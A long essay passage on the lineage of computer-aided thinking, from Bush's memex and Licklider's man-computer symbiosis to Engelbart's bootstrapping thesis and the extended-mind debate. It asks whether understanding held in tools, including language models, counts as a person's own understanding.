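# Engelbart's bootstrapping thesis and tools for thought: do gains in human understanding compound?

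## The idea of thinking with a computer: Bush and Licklider

The bootstrapping thesis is the claim that people can use computers to think better, use that thinking to build better tools, and repeat the cycle, with each round making the next one easier. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, put it forward in 1962. It belongs to a longer tradition of treating the computer as something to think with. The founders of that tradition wrote about the idea before machines could do much of what they wanted.

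Writers in that tradition usually say they want augmentation, which means using tools, language, methods and training to raise what a person can comprehend and solve, while the person still does part of the thinking. A paper map does this for a hiker who has learned to read contour lines and chooses her own route. Automation means having a machine do the task in the person's place, as when a satellite-navigation unit chooses the route and the driver follows it. A tool for thought is a notation, medium or program whose maker wants to change what its user can think, not only how fast a task gets done. A line graph is a simple example, since a parent who plots a child's height against age can see a growth spurt that is hard to spot in a column of the same figures.

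### Bush's memex

Vannevar Bush directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War and coordinated the work of some six thousand scientists. In *As We May Think*, an essay for *The Atlantic Monthly*, Bush (1945) asked what those scientists should do after the war and proposed that they repair the scientific record. Research was piling up faster than anyone could read it, and he pointed out that Mendel's laws of genetics had gone unnoticed for a generation because the publication never reached the few people able to extend them.

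Bush put much of the blame on indexing. A library files an item under a class and a subclass, usually in one place, and a reader who has found it must leave the system and start again to find the next. The mind moves by association, straight from one item to another. He therefore imagined a desk, the "memex", with slanting screens, a keyboard and a store of microfilm so large that a user who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill it. Its essential feature was the link. The user displays two items side by side, taps a key to join them, and can then call up either one from the other. A chain of links forms a named, permanent trail.

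Bush's example is a man who wants to know why the short Turkish bow apparently beat the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. The man links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity when the bow's materials begin to look important, and adds a handwritten page of his own analysis. Years later he copies the whole trail for a friend, who puts it into his own memex.

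Bush meant the memex to leave judgement to its owner. He held that machines could replace repetitive thought but not mature thought. He defined repetitive thought broadly, including both adding a column of figures and drawing conclusions by formal logic once somebody has chosen the premises. He also expected a master's disciples to inherit the "scaffolding" of trails behind his results as well as the results themselves. One person's gains could thus reach the next person, but Bush did not argue that this would make each generation of trail-builders faster than the last.

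### Licklider's two aims

J. C. R. Licklider came to the subject from the psychology of hearing. Fano's memoir of his friend and colleague, *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, describes how Licklider tried to model the perception of sound on analog computers and found them too inflexible. At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose engineers were developing an air-defence system, he encountered digital computers with display screens and light pens. In 1957 he moved to the acoustics firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, which agreed to buy him a computer.

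Three years later, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) gave the idea of thinking with a computer its best-known name, taking the term "symbiosis" from biology. The fig tree cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect cannot eat without the tree, because its larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig. Licklider hoped for an equally close coupling of brains and computers, but said that none yet existed.

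One of Licklider's aims was for computers to help people formulate problems. Computers of the time followed procedures written in advance, and when an unforeseen case came up, the work stopped until someone extended the program. This suited people who already knew what to ask. But Licklider wrote that many problems are very hard to think through beforehand and would be easier to solve by trial and error, with the computer revealing flaws in the reasoning. He also wrote that people could not even state some problems without a computer's help.

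Licklider's other aim was for computers to help people in real time, with the give and take a person has with a colleague whose competence supplements his own. He imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with computers as they were used at the time. The commander would formulate his problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. The result would be a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggested a tactic to simulate, and by then the battle would be long over.

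### The time study

All this assumed that the things computers do well make up a large part of what thinkers do. Licklider looked for a time-and-motion study of scientists, the kind of analysis that industrial engineers make of factory work, and found none. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of his own working hours. He reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, to make a decision or to learn something he needed to know. He spent much more time finding information than digesting it. He once had to compare six experimental measurements of how the intelligibility of speech varies with the ratio of speech to noise, and no two experimenters had defined that ratio in the same way. He needed several hours of calculation to make the data comparable, and then a few seconds to see the answer.

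Licklider recalled another such case near the end of his life, when the historians Aspray and Norberg interviewed him (*J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, 1988). He and a student could make no sense of about a hundred graphs from the student's experiments until they marked the data points with heavy blobs, spread the sheets over a floor and looked down from a mezzanine, where the pattern was obvious.

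The 85 per cent figure is weak evidence. It comes from one person, Licklider, who observed himself and had a case to make. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, dates Licklider's draft proposing a "man-machine system for thinking" to the same summer. Licklider called the sampling inadequate, and said he hoped his pattern was untypical but feared it was not. Record-keeping soon became his main activity, and he gave up the detail he had planned, so Fano goes too far in calling the analysis "detailed and lengthy". The category is also imprecise, because somebody plotting a graph by hand may well be thinking at the same time.

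Even if the figure is roughly right, a machine that did the preparatory work instantly would still leave the other 15 per cent, which limits the speed-up. But Licklider also noticed that his choices of what to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible, and much less on whether he was intellectually capable of solving the problem. Without that burden, a researcher may take on questions he would otherwise have passed over. This is a better reason than the speed-up for calling the proposed system a tool for thought.

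### Who does what

Licklider proposed dividing the work according to what each partner is good at. He described people as slow and noisy but flexible, able to change their own plans as information comes in, and computers as fast and accurate but bound to follow their programs. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask questions, think up models, define the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle the improbable cases that are together too likely to neglect, and fill the gaps where the computer had no suitable routine. The computer would do the work Licklider called "routinizable", which included turning hypotheses into testable models, running the models against data, simulating, calculating, plotting and displaying. In the interview with Aspray and Norberg, he described the split as one between heuristic work, which relies on rules of thumb and judgement, and algorithmic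 work, which follows procedures that somebody can spell out.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, calls the partnership Licklider proposed "co-equal" and contrasts his computer colleague with the human-controlled tool of Engelbart's 1962 report. Licklider's 1960 paper only partly supports this reading. He did compare the computer to a colleague, but he had people evaluate its contributions and gave it "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis, pattern-matching and recognizing relevance. He also qualified the human role, writing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

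### Extension, automation and artificial intelligence

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from older man-machine systems, in which the operator supplied the initiative and direction and the machinery extended his arm or eye. J. D. North had called this "mechanically extended man". Licklider held that such a system contained only one organism, so it could not be a symbiosis.

He was more critical of semi-automatic systems, which engineers had meant to automate fully but could not. The people left in them did the tasks that had proved impractical for the computer. His example, in a 1958 text that Kita quotes, was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the air-defence network developed at Lincoln Laboratory, which he considered too much a matter of "men aiding the machine". The distinction matters for judging any later claim of augmentation, because a person can be busy in a system that does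 nothing for their thinking.

Kita argues that Licklider coined the term "man-computer symbiosis" in an Air Force committee, by the summer of 1958, to resist the general push towards full automation. He also had funding to consider. By 1961 the Air Force had at least three research agendas to consider, for artificial intelligence, bionics and symbiosis. Licklider presented symbiosis as the most practical, but recommended that the Air Force fund artificial intelligence as well.

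Licklider was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He cited a program by Herbert Gelernter that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. His claim was about the period before machines became dominant. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980, which Licklider said would leave perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", but that those years should be the most creative and exciting in the intellectual history of mankind.

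Almost any outcome would fit a range of 10 to 500 years, but the Air Force gave a specific date, which proved wrong. In his notes *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Karpathy (2023) doubted that machines had reached that mark even by December 2023, and thought that computers had begun to make general progress on "thinking" only within about the previous year. He judged the AI programs that Licklider cited to have been false starts, but thought Licklider was right about the long interim of people working with computers.

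### What stood in the way

Licklider admitted that the equipment did not exist and that nobody had written the programs, and he spent much of the paper on the obstacles. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. Time sharing, in which a machine divides its processing time among many users, would spread the cost. He expected a "thinking center" that joined a library to a shared computer within 10 or 15 years, and then a network of such centers.

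Storing any large part of the technical literature in computer memory would have cost billions of dollars, so Licklider expected books to stay in use. He also wanted people to be able to retrieve information by name or by pattern without searching through everything. One promising scheme was Edward Fredkin's "trie" memory, which stores entries letter by letter in a branching structure, so words that begin with the same letters share the space for those letters.

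Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle. People instruct one another by stating goals, whereas a programmer of the time had to tell a computer each step. Someone leaving Boston for Los Angeles, for example, doesn't write down every turn first. Licklider saw two ways around this. Programs might learn to work out their own procedures for reaching a goal, or a person might combine ready-made routines by calling them by name. He found the second way simpler and rather neglected. He turned last to displays and controls, and knew of none as convenient as a pencil and doodle pad.

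He soon had the means to act on the list. From 1962 he directed the Information Processing Techniques Office, a new office in the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. By Kita's count, eight of the first nine organizations it funded in 1963 worked on time sharing. Help with formulating problems came more slowly. According to Fano, Licklider returned to MIT in 1966 and was disappointed by the lack of progress on visual interfaces and on software for building models without writing elaborate programs. He started a group to develop that software, and its library grew to about 2,000 modules. The project seems to have ended around 1974, and he never wrote an overall report on it.

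### Gains that stop and gains that build

Licklider expected the partnership to do intellectual work much more effectively than a person could alone, but he did not say how the improvement would develop over time. It could be a one-off gain, which multiplies performance by a fixed factor. Someone who switches from walking to cycling may get to work in a third of the time, but the trip will be no faster next year. It could also be a compounding gain, which makes later gains larger. For example, $100 saved at 5 per cent interest earns $5 in the first year and, if the saver leaves the interest in the account, $5.25 in the second.

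Most of what Licklider promised seems to be a large but one-time gain, like the bicycle: a machine takes over the researcher's clerical work. Only his remarks on speech recognition hint at gains that compound. He wrote that two or three years earlier, recognizing a sizeable vocabulary had seemed ten or fifteen years away, because it had to wait for knowledge of speech to accumulate. Now some workers expected it in five, partly because computers could speed up research on speech. Computers were thus helping people build a better way of using computers. Licklider drew no general lesson from this, and the five-year forecast was far too optimistic. Karpathy estimated that speech recognition good enough for casual use actually took 62 years.

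Computer hardware did improve exponentially. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that his group had expected the cost-effectiveness of computers to double every two years, so anyone planning for practical use in eight years should do the research on a machine 16 times as good as the eventual users could currently afford. But a machine 16 times as good does not by itself make a person understand 16 times as much. Engelbart went further than Licklider and expected the human gains to build on one another.

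## Engelbart's model of a person with tools, language, methods and training

The expectation that human gains would build on one another rests on a model of how people do hard intellectual work. Engelbart set out the model in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report to the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, that office and the Stanford Research Institute shared the cost of the two-year study behind the report.

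In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a shorter version of the report, Engelbart (1963) called the model "tentative" and warned readers not to take it for a collection of facts. He said he had cited little supporting work because the model was "full of personal constructs from smatterings picked up in many places".

### Comprehension first

Engelbart defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, to understand it well enough for his needs, and to solve it. He first listed three gains in understanding: faster understanding, better understanding, and a useful grasp of situations that used to be too complex. He then listed three gains in solving problems: faster solutions, better solutions, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. He was thinking of diplomats, executives, scientists, lawyers and designers,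 whose problems might last twenty minutes or twenty years, and he excluded "isolated clever tricks".

One of Engelbart's imagined users is an architect who designs a house on a steep hillside with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect enters the walls and floors, views the result from the road above, and asks whether sun glare from the windows could blind a driver. The computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, which the architect could hardly have seen on paper.

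Engelbart put comprehension first because he assumed that the decision that solves a hard problem comes from the state of a person's "mental structure", the internal organization of his images, associations and concepts. He thought that most of the person's earlier work on the problem serves to bring the mental structure to that state. He did not claim to know how the structure develops. It might grow like a garden, come together through practice like a basketball team, or be assembled part by part like a machine. If he was right, a computer that gives a correct answer its user cannot follow skips the development of the mental structure, which his whole account depends on.

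### Four ways of extending ability

People have limited senses and muscles, and they can take only small mental steps. Someone with a perfectly good mind who grew up without cars, libraries or telephones could not drive through traffic or request a library book. Culture helps people overcome these limits, and Engelbart sorted what it provides into four classes of "augmentation means". Artifacts are physical objects for comfort or for handling materials and symbols. Language is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols he attaches to them and thinks with. Methodology is the set of methods, procedures and strategies he uses to organize his work towards a goal. Training develops his skill with the other three until they work in practice.

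A bookkeeper relies on all four. Her ledger is an artifact. "Debit" and "credit" are part of her language, and the rule that every transaction goes into two accounts is part of her methodology. She needed months of training before she could apply the rule without thinking about it.

Engelbart called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Anyone who gets by in a modern society is already part of one, so augmentation in his sense is as old as culture. He wanted to redesign such systems deliberately, treating their changeable parts as an engineer treats the parts of a machine and studying them together because each affects the others. He came to accept W. Ross Ashby's term "intelligence amplification" for this goal, but he attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system.

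### Processes made of processes

On Engelbart's account, people can take only small steps, and the augmentation means break large problems down for them by organizing small processes into larger ones. A few muscle movements make a pencil stroke, and a few strokes make a letter. Writing is in turn part of many larger activities, such as organizing a committee or changing a policy. Each person builds up a repertoire of such processes, which Engelbart compared to a mechanic's tool kit. Because the larger processes share many of the smaller ones, the repertoire forms a hierarchy of capabilities.

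Engelbart distinguished processes by where they take place. An explicit-human process happens entirely inside the person, like thinking of a sentence. An explicit-artifact process runs inside an artifact without human intervention, like the movements in a typewriter between the keystroke and the ink mark. A composite process combines the two.

Engelbart gave the example of writing a memo. The sub-processes are planning it, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing a copy on paper and distributing it. If the memo is a paragraph long, the writer may do the first three in her head, and only the last two are composite. If it is long and difficult, all five are composite, because she plans with a pencil and goes through several drafts. The word "memorandum", which names a particular kind of document with a particular use, is part of the system's language, and the order of the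 steps is part of its methodology.

Someone also has to decide which step to take next, and when. Engelbart called the ability to do this the executive capability. It draws on habit, strategy, rules of thumb, prejudice and intuition, and he believed it contains all of the system's methodology.

To show how much effort it takes to manage the hierarchy, Engelbart compared it to a network of contractors. Each contractor plans a job, writes the specifications, and hires and supervises subcontractors, and only those at the bottom do production work. In intellectual work, one person fills every position and has a fixed amount of attention to divide among them, so keeping track of the work leaves less attention for the work itself. This overhead rises steeply on hard problems, because people solve them by trial and error and each change of plan requires new specifications at every level below. Engelbart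 therefore expected significant gains from a computer even if it helped only with executive work such as planning and supervision.

### Two domains and the boundary between them

The person and the artifacts are the only physical parts of the system, so every composite process eventually breaks down into things the person does and things the artifacts do. Engelbart called these the two domains. Energy passes between them at an interface, and most of it carries information. Engineers already used the term "man-machine interface" for complex machines, but Engelbart pointed out that people have had interfaces with their artifacts for as long as they have used them.

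At a typewriter, the interface is where fingers meet keys. The more important processes lie deeper, in the person who chooses the word and the machine that prints it. Finger movements and key linkages match these processes to each other. A designer who improves only the keys therefore improves the match but doesn't change how the writer chooses words, unless the writer starts to work differently.

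### The writing machine

Engelbart gave the example of an imaginary device, a fast electric typewriter that prints each character with an invisible code in the ink. When the writer runs a pencil-shaped stylus along a line of earlier typing, the machine reads the code and types the same words again. It can store what it reads, so she can move the stylus much faster than the machine types.

The device adds only a quick way to copy text, which is a low-level skill. But the writer can now put together a trial draft from pieces of old ones. She can write her first draft in any order, because it is easy to rearrange later, and rereading it will prompt new ideas that are easy to insert. Since she can follow more complicated trains of thought without getting lost, she may start to keep special files that she both uses and adds to as she works. These files then make still more complex procedures practical.

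In this way, a change spreads up the hierarchy as higher-level skills reorganize around the improved lower one. Engelbart held that changes also spread down, when a new high-level skill creates a use for a low-level one that was available all along. For instance, a writer who starts keeping files of reusable passages now has a reason to label every passage in the same way, which she could always have done.

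The device was a thought experiment, so it shows only that such a chain is possible. But Engelbart had some real experience behind it, having kept his notes for eight years on edge-notched cards that he could sort with a needle. He once tried to write a planning memo for a research project by putting one idea on each card. The cards fell into three groups, about what the memo should achieve, how to organize it and what to put in it. Each group then divided again in the same way.

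Engelbart found the card method promising but could not sustain it. Copying statements from card to card was tedious, and he had no convenient way to record which considerations lay behind which decision. Keeping track of the cards left him too little time and thought for the memo. At least in this case, slow clerical work prevented a more ambitious way of working. But the evidence, like Licklider's time study, is one man's observation of himself.

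### Four stages of symbol use

Engelbart put the computer at the end of a longer development. In the first stage, people handle concepts without words. A man lets a door swing shut, suddenly pictures the person behind him with hot coffee and sticky pastries, and throws back an arm to stop the door. In the second stage, people let symbols stand for concepts. A shepherd with 27 sheep can remember that number and count them instead of remembering what each one looks like. In the third stage, people move symbols around outside their heads, with a stick in the sand or a pencil on paper, which supplements their memory and ability to visualize.

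The fourth stage is automated external symbol manipulation. A computer arranges, stores, recalls and transforms symbols in front of the user, responding quickly to a few instructions. The user could ask to see only the statements that bear on one part of an argument, or have the machine replace every specialist term with her own definition. Engelbart thought people in the third stage could not foresee the concepts of the fourth, just as someone who had never drawn anything could not foresee long division or the bar graph. He called the stages a historical progression in 1962, but "not necessarily historical" in the 1963 version.

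For a mechanism, Engelbart turned to Benjamin Lee Whorf and Alfred Korzybski, who had argued that the language people use affects what they think, because they are less likely to explore a concept that is hard to express. He acknowledged the objection that a language will develop whatever expressions its speakers need. He replied that English had changed far less since Shakespeare than the lives of its speakers had, and concluded that it was unlikely to be the best possible instrument for thinking. This argument is loose, because a language can stay readable for centuries while its speakers develop algebra, chemical formulas and musical notation alongside it.

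His own addition, which he called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, is that "the means by which individuals control the external manipulation of symbols" directly affect how a culture's language and capacity for intellectual work develop. If Whorf was also right, a writing tool influences thought both directly and through the language that develops around it.

### The pencil and the brick

To explore the hypothesis, Engelbart considered imagining a better writing tool and its consequences, but found it easier to make an existing tool worse. He tied a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to writing with an ordinary pencil and to typing. The brick pencil was slower and less precise. Anyone who wanted to hurry had to write larger, and writing a passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm.

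He then asked how civilization would have developed if every pencil had been that heavy. People would have kept records differently, which would have changed commerce and government. Fewer people would have bothered with long calculations or carefully reasoned arguments, so different concepts would have emerged. Written symbols would probably have been different too, each taking far less movement to write.

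Engelbart called this an experiment, but it is better understood as an illustration. He observed only handwriting, not how well anybody understood or solved anything, and a few minutes with a brick cannot show how a language changes over generations. He imagined the effects on commerce and concepts, though they may be plausible. Engelbart also needed to show that better tools raise thinking above its present level. The brick shows only that worse tools can hold back writing, and it does not follow that better ones would bring large gains. The 1963 version leaves the brick out of the corresponding discussion.

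Psychologists have since tested Whorf's idea more directly, and few now accept the strong version, in which a language limits what its speakers can conceive. There is good evidence for smaller effects. In 2007 Jonathan Winawer and colleagues reported that Russian speakers, whose language has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, told two blues apart faster when the shades fell on different sides of that boundary. English speakers had no such advantage, and the Russian speakers lost theirs while silently rehearsing a string of digits.

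A study of number is closer to Engelbart's example of the shepherd. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues described experiments with speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without words for exact numbers. The speakers could match a set of objects exactly while it was in view, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there had been. Number words seem to help people remember quantities that they can perceive without those words. This supports Engelbart's second stage fairly well. It provides little evidence about the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, because the studies compared languages, not writing tools.

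### Are people limited by their intelligence?

Engelbart's whole programme rests on a claim he made early in the report, that the effectiveness of a given person today "has little likelihood of being intelligence limited". He meant that tools, language, methods and training limit people well before their native ability does, so a person can achieve much more without becoming more intelligent. He offered no measurements, but argued that people with the same basic abilities can do very different things depending on what their culture gives them, and that nobody had yet tried to improve tools, language, methods and training together.

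The claim is in some tension with his later statement that basic powers such as memory, intelligence and pattern perception have a "compounded effect". Processes at every level of the hierarchy use these powers, so a small difference in them can make a large difference to the result. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. Someone who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the task about 35 per cent of the time. With 95 per cent success per step, the completion rate rises to about 60 per cent.

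Both statements can be true. There may be a lot of room for improvement through better tools, even if people with better memories get more out of the same tools. The arithmetic also implies a larger gain from the computer than from earlier artifacts, because Engelbart expected it to help at many levels, while they had helped only at the lower ones.

The main evidence against Engelbart comes from research on working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the span of immediate memory at about seven items, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan argued for closer to four. Either number is very small for a problem with hundreds of interacting parts.

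Engelbart expected always to want to work on problems with too many factors to hold in his head, so he put the factors on cards. "If my mental processes were more powerful, I could dispense with the cards," he wrote. Handling the cards took time, but they gave him extra memory. People do the same when they multiply two six-digit numbers on paper. They have to keep only a few digits in mind at a time because the rest are on the page.

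Methods and training can get around the limit as well. Miller pointed out that the items can be "chunks", so a person can hold more small pieces by grouping them under one familiar concept. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised recalling strings of digits, largely by coding them as running times. His span rose from seven digits to 79, but his span for letters was about six. Evidently his general capacity had not changed, and the gain came entirely from a method and the training to use it. This fits the H-LAM/T model well but shows how narrow such a gain can be.

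External symbols have limits. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues gave people graphs of interactions among several variables, which they had to consider together. Performance was worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five. The graphs supplied the information, so remembering it is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. The participants seem to have been unable to relate that many variables at once.

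Engelbart could reply that a better concept might reduce five variables to two, as has often happened in mathematics. But somebody has to find that concept first. His claim is therefore plausible for problems that people can break into small steps, which may be most of them, but much less plausible for problems that people have to understand all at once.

### Why a better tool is not enough

In this model, a change in an artifact matters only through the processes that use it, so a better artifact will lose most of its value without new methods and training. If the owner of the writing machine drafts exactly as she did before, she saves some retyping, but none of the later changes follow. Engelbart wrote that even if a machine for linking and copying his cards went on sale the next day, it would take a good deal of research to develop a methodology that made the most of it.

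Engelbart illustrated the point with a fictional demonstration by an expert user named Joe. Joe shows a visitor how to delete, move and regroup text on a screen, then asks him to develop an argument with the system. The visitor fills five screens with statements in the order they occur to him, much as he would at a typewriter, and uses none of the new operations. Joe remarks that people find it hard to notice that their ordinary methods are methods at all. Engelbart never estimated what share of a tool's value depends on method and training, so the claim that most of it does is a prediction that someone would have to check.

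### What would count against the model

In its most general form, the model is almost impossible to refute. Engelbart's central hypothesis was that intellectual effectiveness depends on factors that people can redesign, and the difficulty of multiplying with Roman numerals is evidence for it. He called for a test of the hypothesis and a measurement of the gains, "if any". But he also wrote that if a research team saw no obvious gains after a year or so, it should start to use more scientific methods. He did not name a result that would have led him to abandon the idea.

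The more specific claims are easier to test. Researchers could give the same new tool to two similar groups and train only one of them in methods designed for it. If both groups did equally well on hard problems after time to practise, methods and training would matter much less than Engelbart thought. The capability hierarchy would be doubtful if people used a new tool for years and became much faster at the low-level task, but still planned their work in the same way and attempted the same problems.

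People would appear to be limited by intelligence after all if repeatedly redesigning tools, methods and training together added almost nothing, and if scores on tests of unaided ability accounted for nearly all the remaining differences between people. Finding that people with better memories do better with the same tools would not be enough, since Engelbart expected that.

A defender could still explain away any of these failures by saying that the methods were not yet right or the training was too short. To rule that out, the researchers would have to specify the methods, the length of training and the size of the expected gain before they began.

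## Whether understanding held in tools is a person's own understanding

Engelbart attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole H-LAM/T system, which does not imply that the person in it understands more. He at first rejected the term "intelligence amplification" because he thought the only hope was to match existing human intelligence better to its problems. He changed his mind after concluding that intelligence comes from organization. Anyone who takes apart a computer doing a sophisticated job will find programs, then machine commands, then circuits, but no single component that contains the intelligence. He thought the same was true of a brain and its nerve cells, so he accepted that a person and his tools could together have more intelligence than the person has alone.

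But Engelbart also wrote that the system is engaged in "developing comprehension within the individual". A system can improve without this happening. A pharmacist with a database of drug interactions may catch more dangerous prescriptions than she would alone, yet understand the interactions no better. Philosophers have argued for decades about the closely related question of whether a tool can be part of someone's mind.

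### The extended mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that understanding held in tools can be a person's own. They began with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can turn a shape in their heads in about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to turn it on the screen in about 300. They often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so turning it on the screen is part of how they think about the problem.

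Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They thought the implant's work would count as part of his thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside his head. The dispute is about whether that difference matters, so nobody can assume that it does. Clark and Chalmers concluded that if people would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, they should also call it that when it happens outside. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

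Clark and Chalmers extended the argument from processes to beliefs by comparing two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone to 51st Street, even if nothing inside his head had been different.

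Clark and Chalmers thought a note counts as a belief only under certain conditions. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts what he finds. He also consciously accepted each item before he wrote it down, though they were unsure whether to require this, since people can pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing. They thought the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

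Someone who consults a language model all day may now meet the conditions of reliance, access and trust, but she usually cannot meet the condition of earlier acceptance, because the model generates its answer after she asks. Some philosophers have therefore revised the framework. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposed adding maintainability as a condition. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for work with generative AI, which they place between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend into a tool.

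### Part of the mind, or something it uses?

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, joked that by this reasoning a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They called this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. An object may interact closely with a thinker without being part of her thinking, just as the nerves that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle. They argued that deciding what belongs to a mind requires an account of what makes a process cognitive. Their own account requires representations that do not get their meaning from convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because English speakers use them in a certain way, but his thought of a tree needs no such agreement. They admitted that psychology has no well-established account of this kind.

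Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replied that much of the dispute came from miscommunication. He agreed that a pencil doesn't think, and neither does a single neuron, but he argued that a notebook, like a neuron, can be part of a system that thinks. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the argument commits the fallacy, but they add the condition that the whole system must take responsibility for how it handles meaning. Otto's notebook seems to contribute nothing to meeting that condition, because Otto has to notice and correct any wrong address in it.

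Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defended the more modest embedded view, which holds that thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings but that these remain things the thinker uses. He pointed out that anyone with a telephone could once reach a directory operator easily, relied on the operator for numbers and accepted the answers without question. Unless Otto must also have accepted the information earlier, he would therefore count as believing every listed number. Adding that condition makes his beliefs depend on something that happens inside his head, so it seems more natural to call the notebook a tool.

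Rupert also compared notebooks with memory as psychologists study it. Bobrow and Bower had people learn pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". Those who made up a sentence linking each pair remembered the words better than those who read a ready-made one. Someone who can look up the pairs in a notebook should do equally well either way. Clark and Chalmers had anticipated this kind of objection with the example of Lucy, who has an unusually poor connection to her own memory but still has beliefs. This is a fair answer about belief but does not help much with understanding, which may well depend on how much of the work a person has done herself.

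The embedded view is more useful for judging augmentation because it separates the person's contribution from the tool's. Supporters of the extended mind can accept most of this. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound".

### From belief to understanding

Even if Otto's notebook contains one of his beliefs, understanding requires much more than belief. A student may know from her teacher that the Moon is the main cause of the tides but not know why most coasts get two high tides a day. Several philosophers describe what she lacks as a set of abilities. Alison Hills includes following someone else's explanation, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusions in similar cases. Stephen Grimm emphasizes grasping what depends on what, so that a person can say how things would differ if some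 condition changed. Catherine Elgin describes understanding as a grasp of a whole body of information that a person can use to reason and act. She allows that information to include useful simplifications that are not strictly true, such as a frictionless plane.

These philosophers disagree about other matters, including whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, but their accounts together suggest checking whether a person can explain, draw inferences, handle variations of the case and spot errors. Some people seem to understand things they cannot explain. A mechanic may hear what is wrong with an engine and be unable to say how he knows. He could still predict what will happen when he tightens a belt, so a test of understanding should accept actions as well as words.

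A notebook can store an explanation but cannot adapt it to a new case, so its owner could write down the answers to a hundred variations and still be stuck on the next one. A language model can often explain a case that nobody has written down, answer a follow-up question and point out an error. A person and a model together might therefore pass all four tests, but if the model supplied every answer, the person has not passed any of them.

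John Searle described a similar situation in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions written in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding a word. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and room understands Chinese, but even if they are right, the man himself still doesn't understand it.

The conditions for extended belief can also work against understanding. Otto has to accept his notebook's contents automatically for them to count as his beliefs, but a person who understands something has to be able to question what she reads about it, even if she doesn't question every answer. The more automatically someone accepts a model's explanations, the stronger the case for calling the model part of her mind, and the less likely she is to catch its mistakes.

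### Four cases

A drop in performance when a tool is taken away doesn't prove that the understanding was in the tool. Someone who divides 952 by 7 on paper and gets 136 does each step herself and uses the paper only to keep track of the figures. She may still understand very little, since many children follow the procedure correctly without knowing that the 1 in 136 stands for a hundred sevens, which use up 700 of the 952. If she does know this, she can see that 1,360 would be far too large an answer, and that 959 divided by 7 must be 137. Without the paper she might get the answer wrong, but she could still explain how division works.

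Otto's case involves almost nothing to understand, because an address is a single fact. But suppose he finds 53rd Street closed. If he knows how Manhattan's numbered streets run, he can go around by 52nd or 54th, using understanding he has without the notebook. If he can only look up what to do when the street is closed, he will be lost as soon as something happens that his notes don't cover.

The four-colour theorem is a harder case. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer. They supposed that some map needs five colours, and considered the smallest one. They showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand, but that none of these arrangements can occur in it. If one did, a mathematician could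 replace it with something simpler, colour the resulting smaller map with four colours, and use that colouring to colour the original with four. So no map needs five colours. The computer took about 1,200 hours to check the arrangements, far more work than anyone could do by hand.

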